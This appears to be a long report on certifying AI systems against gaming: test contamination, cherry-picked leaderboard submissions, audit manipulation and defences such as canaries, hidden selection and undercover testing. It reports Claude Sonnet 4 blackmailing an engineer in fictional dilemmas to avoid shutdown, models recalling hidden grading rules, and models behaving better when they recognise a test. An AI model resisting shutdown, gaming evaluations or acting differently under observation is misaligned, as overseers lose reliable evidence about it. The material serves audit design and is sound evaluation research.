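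The guarantee also depends on drawing the groups correctly. If a group that the auditor considers harmless contains one harmful version, the platform can recommend that version to everyone. High average agreement among the people who check the groups is therefore not enough, because the platform can concentrate on the few versions they got wrong. Groups can also grow too large through a chain of small changes that each seem to preserve the meaning. A news report about self-harm might end up in the same group as a video that encourages it, and a platform that showed only the report would get the worse rating.

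Sometimes the software underrates every version of a harmful item. If the highest rating in the group is 0.05, the guarantee at a limit of 0.20 is 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately, as uncertified, until the software improves.

### Training on the test

The most familiar way to spoil a test of a language model is to train the model on it. Test contamination means that test questions have entered a model's training data, so its score partly reflects memory. This can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous collections of text and many tests are online. MLCommons, an industry and academic group that runs AI tests, notes in *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) that even developers with policies against contamination struggle to keep test questions out.

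Deliberate contamination takes little data. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and a second on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six complete tests, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53% on the tests, against 42% for the first. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61%. Fewer than 4,000 contaminated examples therefore produced more than half the gain that 1.2 million ordinary examples did.

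In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured contamination in four base models, models their developers have not yet turned into assistants. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and answer matched the test's, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

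A certifier can check whether a model recites a test's questions and use the result to reject a suspicious score. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one question, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among four models. Its real ability probably lies between the two figures, since it might have solved some leaked questions anyway. A clean result does not rule out that the model was trained on the test, because the check misses questions that a model has memorised but does not recite.

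Models may also learn how examiners mark a test. In one task, the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to harmonise a melody for four voices. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but the hidden marking software checked them. When asked to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges. It might have learned the usual ranges from music textbooks, so this example is weak evidence on its own. But an automated judge found mentions of hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a separate experiment, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate on 89 programming tasks fell from 84% to 68% when the researchers altered the tasks slightly. Memorisation of the original tasks is a likely reason, though the altered tasks may also have been harder.

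Contamination helps a model more when the test questions are badly written. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, its own public programming test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task required a function name that its description never mentioned. A model that remembers the official solution will pass such a task, while a more capable model that has never seen the solution will probably fail.

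A company can also train on cases that resemble the test without using any of its questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples to about 1%.

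The training improved the model's score on the original test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because it makes the problem harder to detect without solving much of it. They trained another model on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. That model improved as much on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the training text, and did best on a broader assessment. A certifier who used only the original test would have given both models almost the same score.

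Training on cases that resemble the test can be legitimate. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible for narrow problems, such as a known trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. A hospital would also want the medical chatbot's developer to train it on thousands of descriptions of heart attacks. The training becomes a problem when the certificate covers something much broader, such as recognising emergencies in general. A scheme can require companies to declare any training data designed to resemble the test. The certifier can then run a second test with different kinds of cases and investigate any large gap between the two results.

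### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

A company can also improve its result by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

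*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they withdrew. To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

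LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two scores are within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but a company that can keep the higher of two uncertain scores still gains from the uncertainty. LMArena estimates the gain at only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. It also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. This criticism seems fair, and the paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

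LMArena's estimate accounts for luck, but versions of a model can also differ in ways that affect the votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena considers choosing the better version a real improvement and says that a good test should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if votes are what matters. A certifier needs to be more careful, because the version that scores highest on a safety test may not be the safest.

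A developer can submit a different version of a model for testing than the one it releases. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of the models, Maverick, took second place on LMArena with a score of 1417. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in fine print that it had submitted an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which the public could not use. This did not explicitly break LMArena's rules, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. AiNews reported that several older models beat the public version when LMArena tested it.

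Meta said it experimented with many custom versions, and denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different tests. A certifier should therefore run all the tests on the same version and identify that exact version on the certificate. The certifier must also confirm that customers get the same one.

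Selective submission is especially dangerous when a test has a pass mark, because one lucky result is enough. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tries are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in 27 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75,

or about 75%. Versions of the same model share many faults, so the tries would not be fully independent and the true chance would probably be lower. Even so, a certifier who hears only about the one pass has no way to allow for the other 26 tries.

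Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Three independent tries would still give the unsafe system a 14% chance of passing. LMArena (2025) instead lets companies test as many private versions as the site can handle. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, the released model's score stays "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

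Retesting on new questions is a good way to catch systems that passed by luck. If the version that the company selects after 27 tries has to pass again on new questions, the unsafe system's chance of certification falls from 75% to about 4%. But a second test of the same kind does not help when the company has selected the version that best suits that kind of test. LMArena still lists only public models, and earlier defended itself by saying that it publishes only the released model's score. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison objected that hiding the other scores rewards companies for gaming and deprives the public of useful information.

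A certification scheme can register each attempt and the version being tested before testing begins. A company could not then withdraw a bad result, and the certificate could state how many attempts it took. Certifiers would have to share the register, or a company that failed with one certifier could start again with another.

A single attempt would be unfair, since a safe system sometimes fails by chance and a company that fixes a real fault deserves another try. The scheme could allow, say, three attempts, each with new questions and a description of what the company changed. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5%, the chance on each attempt would have to be about 1.7%, which requires a longer test or a stricter pass mark.

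### How many tests a claim needs

One hundred test conversations are far too few to show that the medical chatbot misses no more than 1% of heart attacks, even with a pass mark of 99. A chatbot that misses 3% would still pass about one time in five. A score of 99 out of 100 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 5%.

The calculation is simplest when there are no failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%. That gives

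p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Passing 300 tests without a failure supports the claim that a system's failure rate is below about 1%. Rarer harms need proportionally more tests, about 3,000 for a rate below 1 in 1,000 and about 3 million for a rate below 1 in a million.

A pass mark must also give good systems a good chance of passing. With 300 tests and no failures allowed, a chatbot that misses 0.5% of heart attacks meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures is much better at telling such a chatbot from a worse one.

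| Number of tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.5% | If it is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 91% | 74% | 19% |
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The first test is easy for good and bad chatbots alike, while the second protects patients but fails most good chatbots. The third is reasonably good at both protecting patients and passing good chatbots, but it costs more. Companies that can't afford long tests are more likely to fail unfairly, which gives them another reason to want several attempts. The certifier should fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise it could stop as soon as the results look good, or a company could ask for more tests only after a bad start.

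These figures assume that the tests are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose 300 test conversations cover 30 medical situations, each worded ten ways. A chatbot that misunderstands a situation will probably fail in several of its wordings. If the correlation between results for the same situation is 0.5, a standard approximation treats the 300 conversations as equivalent to only about 55 independent ones. Passing all of them would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. A certificate should therefore state the number of distinct situations as well as the number of conversations.

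Running more tests does not help if the test conversations are unlike those of real patients. Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers look for the cases in which a safeguard fails. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For deliberate misuse, a certifier learns more by paying skilled testers to break the safeguard and reporting how long they took than by calculating an average failure rate.

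Nobody can run enough ordinary tests to show directly that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations. The certifier can test situations in which the harm is more likely and check whether several safeguards would have to fail at once for the harm to occur. It should then state the limit that the tests support, since reporting "no failures in 3,000 tests" is more honest than calling the system "safe".

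### Secret tests and the right to check them

Contamination is the main argument for keeping test questions secret. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, an independent framework for judging AI tests, which gave 26 of them a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity. Companies had learned to game the tests, or the tests no longer distinguished between systems. MLCommons has its own test to promote, but SWE-bench Verified, which lasted about 18 months, also suggests that tests wear out quickly.

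AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, lets companies prepare without giving them the official test. Its 24,000 human-written prompts cover 12 categories of hazard, and MLCommons divides them into a practice set, which companies can request, and a private official set. Companies can also take a practice test online. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says they may use the online results internally but not publish them under the MLCommons name, which stops a company from advertising its best practice score. But the online test uses about half of all the prompts, chosen at random, so a company could try many versions of its system and submit the one that did best on half of the exam. It would be safer for the online test to use separate prompts of the same kind.

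When a certifier sends secret questions to a system that runs on the company's own servers, the company can record them. A contract can forbid this, and technical barriers can help prevent it. In a pilot described by Google DeepMind (2026), the company could not see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator could not see the model's weights. Without such protection, the certifier should treat every question it has used as public.

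Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but the new ones may be easier or harder than the old. A company could then pass in March with a system that would have failed in June. Certifiers can try old and new questions on the same few reference systems and adjust the pass mark if the results differ. Even when the questions are new, companies can still train for a familiar type of question. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, warns that models can adapt to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its visitors write new questions every day.

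The strongest objection to secret tests is that their errors can go unnoticed. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read both the tasks and the marking software. A company that fails a secret test may have no way to show that a question was ambiguous or that the examiner marked a good answer as wrong. Other researchers cannot repeat the test, so everyone has to trust the organisation that wrote it, which may sell services to some of the companies it tests.

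A scheme can publish its subjects, marking rules, pass mark and sample questions in advance, and keep only the current questions private. When it retires a set of questions, it can publish them with each system's answers so that others can check the marking. A company that wants to challenge a result before then could ask an independent expert to examine the disputed questions in confidence. If the expert finds a question faulty, the certifier should remove it for every company that took the test, including those that benefited from it.

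Worst-case scoring, which Burnat and Davidson proposed for recommendations, can also make chatbot tests harder to game. The certifier asks each question in several wordings and counts only the worst answer, so the company gains nothing from training the chatbot to handle one wording well. This also makes the test much stricter. A chatbot that fails each wording 1% of the time, independently, will fail at least one of ten wordings for almost 10% of questions. The certifier should therefore set a separate pass mark for worst-case scores before testing, and exclude wordings no real patient would use. Publishing the average score as well would help hospitals distinguish a chatbot that occasionally fails on an odd wording from one that does not recognise a heart attack.

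## Checking that auditors get the same answers as users

A company can defeat even a well-designed test by recognising the certifier's questions and answering them differently from users' questions. Recognising them is often easy, because auditors may have to announce themselves in advance and many send their questions through a separate channel that the company built for them. Researchers call this audit manipulation, or fairwashing when it hides unfair treatment. It requires a decision by the company, unlike cases in which a model recognises a test by itself.

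### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the limits and appealed to enough customers, so they wrote software that recognised the test. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the clues included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

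Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*). It paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

The laboratory test could not expose the fraud because the cars passed it. The first public evidence came in 2014 from researchers at West Virginia University, who had measured emissions on the road. Even then, regulators needed about 18 months to get an admission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how employees blamed the road results on innocent technical faults in the meantime. Volkswagen also issued a software update that it presented as an improvement but that made the cars better at recognising a test.

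The settlement requires Volkswagen to test its cars in use, with the type of portable equipment used to catch it. The Environmental Protection Agency added screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests to its own checks, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### Meta's ad library in Japan

Meta's case is less clear-cut. Anyone can search its database of Facebook and Instagram advertisements by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the database to look for scams, and Meta feared that they would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Carrier Management (2025) republished a Reuters investigation into Meta's response, based on internal documents.

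Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams that came up. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months, staff reported finding none for four days in a row. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but Reuters did not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta later used the method in other countries.

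Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because Meta also removed them from its platforms. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the EU's Digital Services Act, and called on it to overhaul its handling of scam advertisements, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

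As Stone pointed out, nobody in Japan could still see the deleted advertisements, so Meta, unlike Volkswagen, was not showing regulators one thing and users another. But the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their usual keywords found 5% of all scam advertisements. If Meta deleted every one of those, the regulators' searches would find no scams, while users could still see the other 95%. Regulators could have reduced this problem by changing their keywords often and sampling advertisements at random.

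### How two answers can hide a disparity

A company may need to alter very few answers to pass. Research on this problem often uses a simple measure of fairness, the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' chances of getting a favourable answer:

d = P(favourable answer | group 1) − P(favourable answer | group 2).

If hiring software invites 40% of male applicants and 29% of female applicants to an interview, the gap is 0.11. The measure does not account for differences in qualifications, so a gap alone does not prove discrimination.

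Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a company has to change. If the largest permitted gap is ε and the smaller group in the audit has n_min members, the number of changes is at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up.

An auditor might send 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and allow their invitation rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The software invites 80 men (40%) and 58 women (29%), so the company would fail. If the company changes two of the women's rejections to invitations, which is 0.5% of its answers, the gap falls from 11 points to 10 and it passes. If only 40 of the applications came from women, one change would be enough, because each woman would count for 2.5 points. An auditor should therefore include similar numbers from each group.

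### Canaries

One defence is to include canaries, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. For example, the auditor could submit some of the applications through the public website first and record the results. If the company gives a different answer to one of them in the audit, the auditor knows that it isn't giving auditors the same answers as users.

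Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k.

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers the company altered, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the company cannot tell a canary from any other question. If the company recognises a canary, it will answer it honestly.

With two altered answers among 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, the probability of catching the company is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Fifty canaries would raise it only to about 18%. Canaries are good at catching a company that alters many answers, but here the company needs to alter only two.

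The formula also assumes that the software always gives the same answer to the same question. A chatbot may not, so one changed answer would prove little. The auditor would have to ask each canary question several times through both channels and compare how often the answers differ.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to force the company to alter more answers. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. With the same numbers as before, the audit would work like this:

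1. The company and the auditor agree on 2,000 applications that resemble those the software really handles.
2. The company runs its software on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short code calculated from the table, which commits the company to these answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor selects 400 applications at random, adds a few canaries and retrieves only those answers. The company cannot see which ones.
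4. The auditor verifies that the answers came from the original table, calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. Without decrypting the list, the company's computer multiplies it by the table of answers and returns a result that only the auditor can read. This takes about a thousandth of a second for a 128-kilobyte table, which is far larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers require. The auditor learns no more about the software than in an ordinary audit of 400 questions, which should make companies more willing to accept the procedure.

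The company no longer knows which answers count, so it must reduce the gap across the whole table and leave a margin for bad luck in the auditor's selection. The paper proves that a company will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if the gap in the whole table is no more than

ε − √(2 × ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n_min).

For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root is 0.209. The table has 1,000 applications from each group, so hiding a disparity of 0.01 takes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes. That is 11% of the table, and five canaries would detect the changes about 37% of the time.

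### Why the protection may be weaker

The improvement from 2% to 37% depends on how the company behaves. The paper says that a deceptive company must falsify many more answers, but its theorem proves only that 220 changes are enough. A company could succeed with far fewer. Ten changes would bring the gap in the whole table down to the limit, and the random selection would then be about as likely to favour the company as to hurt it. Ten out of 2,000 is 0.5%, the same share as two out of 400, so five canaries would again catch the company only 2% of the time.

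The theorem also requires a limit of at least 0.209, because the company must bring its gap 0.209 below the limit and the gap cannot be smaller than zero. In the hiring example, where the limit is 0.10, 220 changes would give women an advantage of 11 percentage points, and the company would probably fail for being unfair to men.

Under a standard approximation, which is more realistic for that example, random selection typically moves the measured gap by about 4 percentage points in either direction, much more than the 1-point disparity the company wants to hide.

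| Audit | Answers changed | Company's chance of passing | Chance that five canaries detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows the 400 questions | 2 of 400 | 100% | 2% |
| Hidden selection, no cheating | 0 of 2,000 | About 40% | 0% |
| Hidden selection, modest cheating | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 2% |
| Hidden selection, cautious cheating | 80 of 2,000 | About 95% | 15% |
| Hidden selection, the theorem's condition | 220 of 2,000 | At least 95%, if the limit is 0.21 or more | 37% |

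The chances of passing in this table ignore the canaries. They show that a company that wants to be almost certain of passing does have to cheat more, and that chance has a large effect on the result. An honest company with a gap of 0.09, which is within the limit, would fail about 40% of the time. The auditor could reduce this problem by reading more answers, but a dishonest company would then need a smaller margin too.

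Godinot and colleagues tested their method on data about credit, criminal reoffending and hate speech. They simulated companies that hid half of their unfairness, and found that hiding the selection roughly doubled the chance of catching these companies. In the best case, for race in the reoffending data, an audit with 50 canaries detected the manipulation 90% of the time, compared with 68% for an ordinary audit. In the worst case, the figures were 2.8% and 1.5%.

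This doubling largely follows from the design of the experiment. In all seven comparisons, the theorem's condition was impossible to meet, so the researchers had the company remove its entire gap, which requires changing about twice the share of answers that removing half the gap does. A company willing to take a risk would not have to remove all of it.

Hiding the selection is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and a company can no longer be sure of passing by altering a couple of answers. But the auditor also needs many more canaries, about 170 for an even chance of detecting the company that changes 10 answers. The company also knows all 2,000 applications, so it can still treat the whole set more carefully than it treats real applicants. Godinot and colleagues note that running the software directly on encrypted questions would avoid this, but would take much more computation.

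### Keeping the auditor's reference data private

An auditor who cannot find out how the software treats real users may still know the correct answers to some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of such cases and expects an honest system to be reasonably accurate on them. A company that changes answers to appear fair will usually make some of them wrong, and too many errors will make the auditor suspicious.

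Suppose the auditor has 1,000 cases, half from each group, and accepts an error rate of up to 18%. A company whose system is wrong 15% of the time can turn 30 correct answers into wrong ones without exceeding the limit. If all these changes are in one group, they hide a gap of 6 percentage points. The company can hide a larger gap if some of its changes happen to correct mistakes.

The auditor must keep the correct answers secret, because a company that knew them could begin with the changes that both narrow the fairness gap and correct an error, making it look fairer and more accurate at once. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that a company can always imitate a fair system during the audit if it knows which systems the auditor would consider plausible and at least one of them is fair. Public test data therefore cannot prevent this kind of cheating. As with secret test questions,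 the auditor should replace private data after using it.

The researchers tested the idea on Minnesota census data, where models predicted whether people had a job, and on celebrity photographs, where they predicted features such as a smile. To simulate a dishonest company, they took four standard methods for making a model fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. Without any limit on errors, these methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

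They then allowed only manipulation the auditor would not detect, and varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was recognising smiles, the unfairness a company could hide shrank to almost nothing as the audit grew. In the other three comparisons shown, a company could still hide some unfairness even in large audits. Smiles are easy to recognise, so the auditor can insist on high accuracy. Employment is harder to predict, so the auditor has to tolerate some honest errors, which lets a company pass off deliberate errors as honest.

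A more basic limitation is that if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, altering the system's answers to close its gap will not make them look less plausible, so the auditor cannot detect the change. Private reference data are therefore most useful for easy tasks with clear answers. They could help with the medical chatbot's heart attack test, because doctors can agree on the right advice, but would help much less with predicting who will be good at a job.

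### Asking questions as an ordinary user

An auditor can check more directly by asking the same questions undercover, through the public website or app. This is like testing a Volkswagen on the road rather than in the laboratory. Researchers have found differences this way, for instance between TikTok's official data channel and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Ordinary software faults may cause such differences, but researchers using only the official channel would not have found them.

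*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one channel cannot detect a company that gives consistent, fair-looking answers through it, however many questions the auditor asks. A second channel solves this problem even if the two channels do not match perfectly. In a hiring audit, for example, the official channel may state each applicant's sex while the public website accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess the sex from the first name and allow for some wrong guesses.

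In the researchers' simulation, a system gave women a favourable answer 24% as often as men, although the rule required at least 80%. The company hid this by changing about a third of the unfavourable answers for women in the audit channel. A rule for guessing sex from French names was right 94.2% of the time. The researchers report that 127 cross-checks out of 750 questions gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. Their formula gives almost 100% for the same inputs, so the exact figure is uncertain. Both results still suggest that a modest number of cross-checks can expose manipulation on this scale.

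The auditor must estimate the number of accidental mismatches from independent data, such as a census. If the company supplied the estimate, it could claim that the two channels often disagree by accident and so explain away its manipulation.

Small differences take more tests to detect. Suppose the medical chatbot misses 1% of heart attacks in the audit and 3% in public use. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a certifier would need about 770 test conversations through each channel. It would also have to spread them over many accounts and write them as patients would, or the company might recognise them as tests.

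The legal position of auditors who use public channels is uncertain. The paper argues that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act concentrate on official audit channels and do not address auditors' access to public ones. A company's terms of use may forbid automated or false accounts, and an auditor who breaks them could be sued or lose access. A certification scheme can avoid this by requiring applicants to consent to undercover testing. The company would know that such tests could happen, but not when or from which accounts.

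### Evidence from users

Users can also give the certifier copies of their own conversations, which show how the system treats people an auditor would struggle to imitate, such as someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

Each conversation is easy to collect, but recruiting volunteers and removing personal details take work. Messages to a medical chatbot contain sensitive information about health, sometimes including other people's, so the certifier needs to get users' informed consent and store the messages securely.

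People who received dangerous advice have more reason to donate their conversations than people who received good advice, so donated conversations cannot show how often the chatbot fails. The certifier can instead use them as a source of questions, put each question to the chatbot again through both the audit channel and an undercover account, and compare the answers. Comparing the audit's answer only with the answer in the donated conversation would be misleading, because a rare bad answer may not recur even if the company is honest.

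Some of the evidence may also be false. A competitor could invent bad conversations, and the company could send the certifier large numbers of good ones. Collecting data through several auditors carries a similar risk, since one of them may be working with the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes AUDITOPUS, a method that compares each auditor's new results with that auditor's earlier ones. Because it doesn't compare auditors with each other, it doesn't treat an honest auditor as suspect for getting unusual results.

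### Looking inside the system

With black-box access, an auditor can only compare answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that this is an unreliable way to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. White-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to other material, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results.

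Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access to a model helps auditors. In one experiment, they trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a question with the model's response to a different one. Another neural network, acting as the auditor, tried to identify the swapped answers. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive, and the early stages helped most, perhaps because they are closest to the original question.

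For estimating a fairness gap, by contrast, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than deeper access did. A certifier could therefore accept limited access for measuring a gap but require deeper access for checking that the answers are genuine. Both experiments used models much simpler than a commercial chatbot, so the results can help set priorities but do not show how much access a real audit needs.

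Sometimes the best evidence is in the company's records of how it runs the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists such records, including request logs, the model's standing instructions and the configuration of the surrounding software. These could show that the certifier's questions went to a different model from the one users get. Reading them takes less specialised skill than interpreting a neural network, but the auditor needs the company's cooperation or a legal right to see them. The auditor must also confirm that the records are complete and that the model it inspects is the one in use. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs may help with this.

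Working at the company's offices does not guarantee this access. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in what Goyal and colleagues call the only outside investigation. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Even an auditor who can see the code may miss manipulation that happened before the audit. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, begin from the fact that equally accurate models often disagree about individual people. A lender in a dispute with one applicant could exploit this in two ways:

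- It could edit the model's parameters to reverse that applicant's result. In a sufficiently flexible model, everyone else's result can stay the same. Black-box tests would not reveal the edit, but an auditor with the training data and code could find it by reproducing the original model.
- It could train many reasonable models and keep the one that rejects the applicant. The code and data would then reproduce exactly the model in use, so the auditor would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the company has to register in advance which models it will try and how it will choose between them.

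In tests on four standard datasets, the researchers could reverse almost any individual decision by editing the parameters, with little effect on overall accuracy. In both cases the auditor and the users would get the same answers, so undercover questions would not help either.

| Method | Main costs | Permission needed | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover questions | Many conversations and accounts | Best obtained from the company in advance, since its terms may forbid them | Differences between audit answers and public ones | Rare differences, and manipulation that affects both channels |
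| User-donated data | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their privacy | Users' informed consent | Failures in situations that auditors did not foresee | Failures that users do not notice or report |
| Inspection of internals and records | Experts, secure facilities and the company's time | The company's cooperation or a legal right | Swapped answers, edited parameters and separate treatment of audit questions | A favourable choice among honestly trained models, or a model that the company conceals |

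Undercover questions are a sensible first check for most certifiers, because they require nothing from the company. If they reveal a difference, the certifier can ask for the logs and the model. Volkswagen kept selling its cars while regulators worked through its excuses, so the scheme should also set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for a company to explain any difference with evidence that the certifier can test. If the company does not, the certifier should refuse or suspend the certificate.

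## Testing models that can recognise a test

An honest company's model can wrongly pass certification if it behaves better when it takes a situation for a test. Suppose the medical chatbot is especially careful with messages that read like exam questions, with textbook symptoms in tidy sentences. It may send every test patient to hospital but miss a heart attack when a real patient writes "chest feels weird, prob nothing". The company has not switched any answers and may not know about the problem. Undercover questions would also fail to reveal the problem if they read like exam questions, because the chatbot reacts to their wording rather than the channel they come through.

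### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may recognise a test, say so in its answer or written reasoning, or act differently because of it. Only a change in behaviour invalidates the result. If a medical chatbot remarks that a message looks like a test but gives the advice it would give any patient, its pass is valid. If it gives better advice than patients get, the pass is invalid, even if the chatbot never mentions the test.

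*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that how well a model spots tests does not predict how well it can act on that knowledge or control it. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour.

Recognition is the easiest to measure, because testers can ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For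 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the same company's older ones.

These scores depend heavily on the method. Questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. All the models also rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini. A certifier should therefore choose the questions separately for each model and take the real transcripts from the same family of models. Even then, the score is best read as an upper limit, since a model may recognise a test when asked but not otherwise. The score also depends on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

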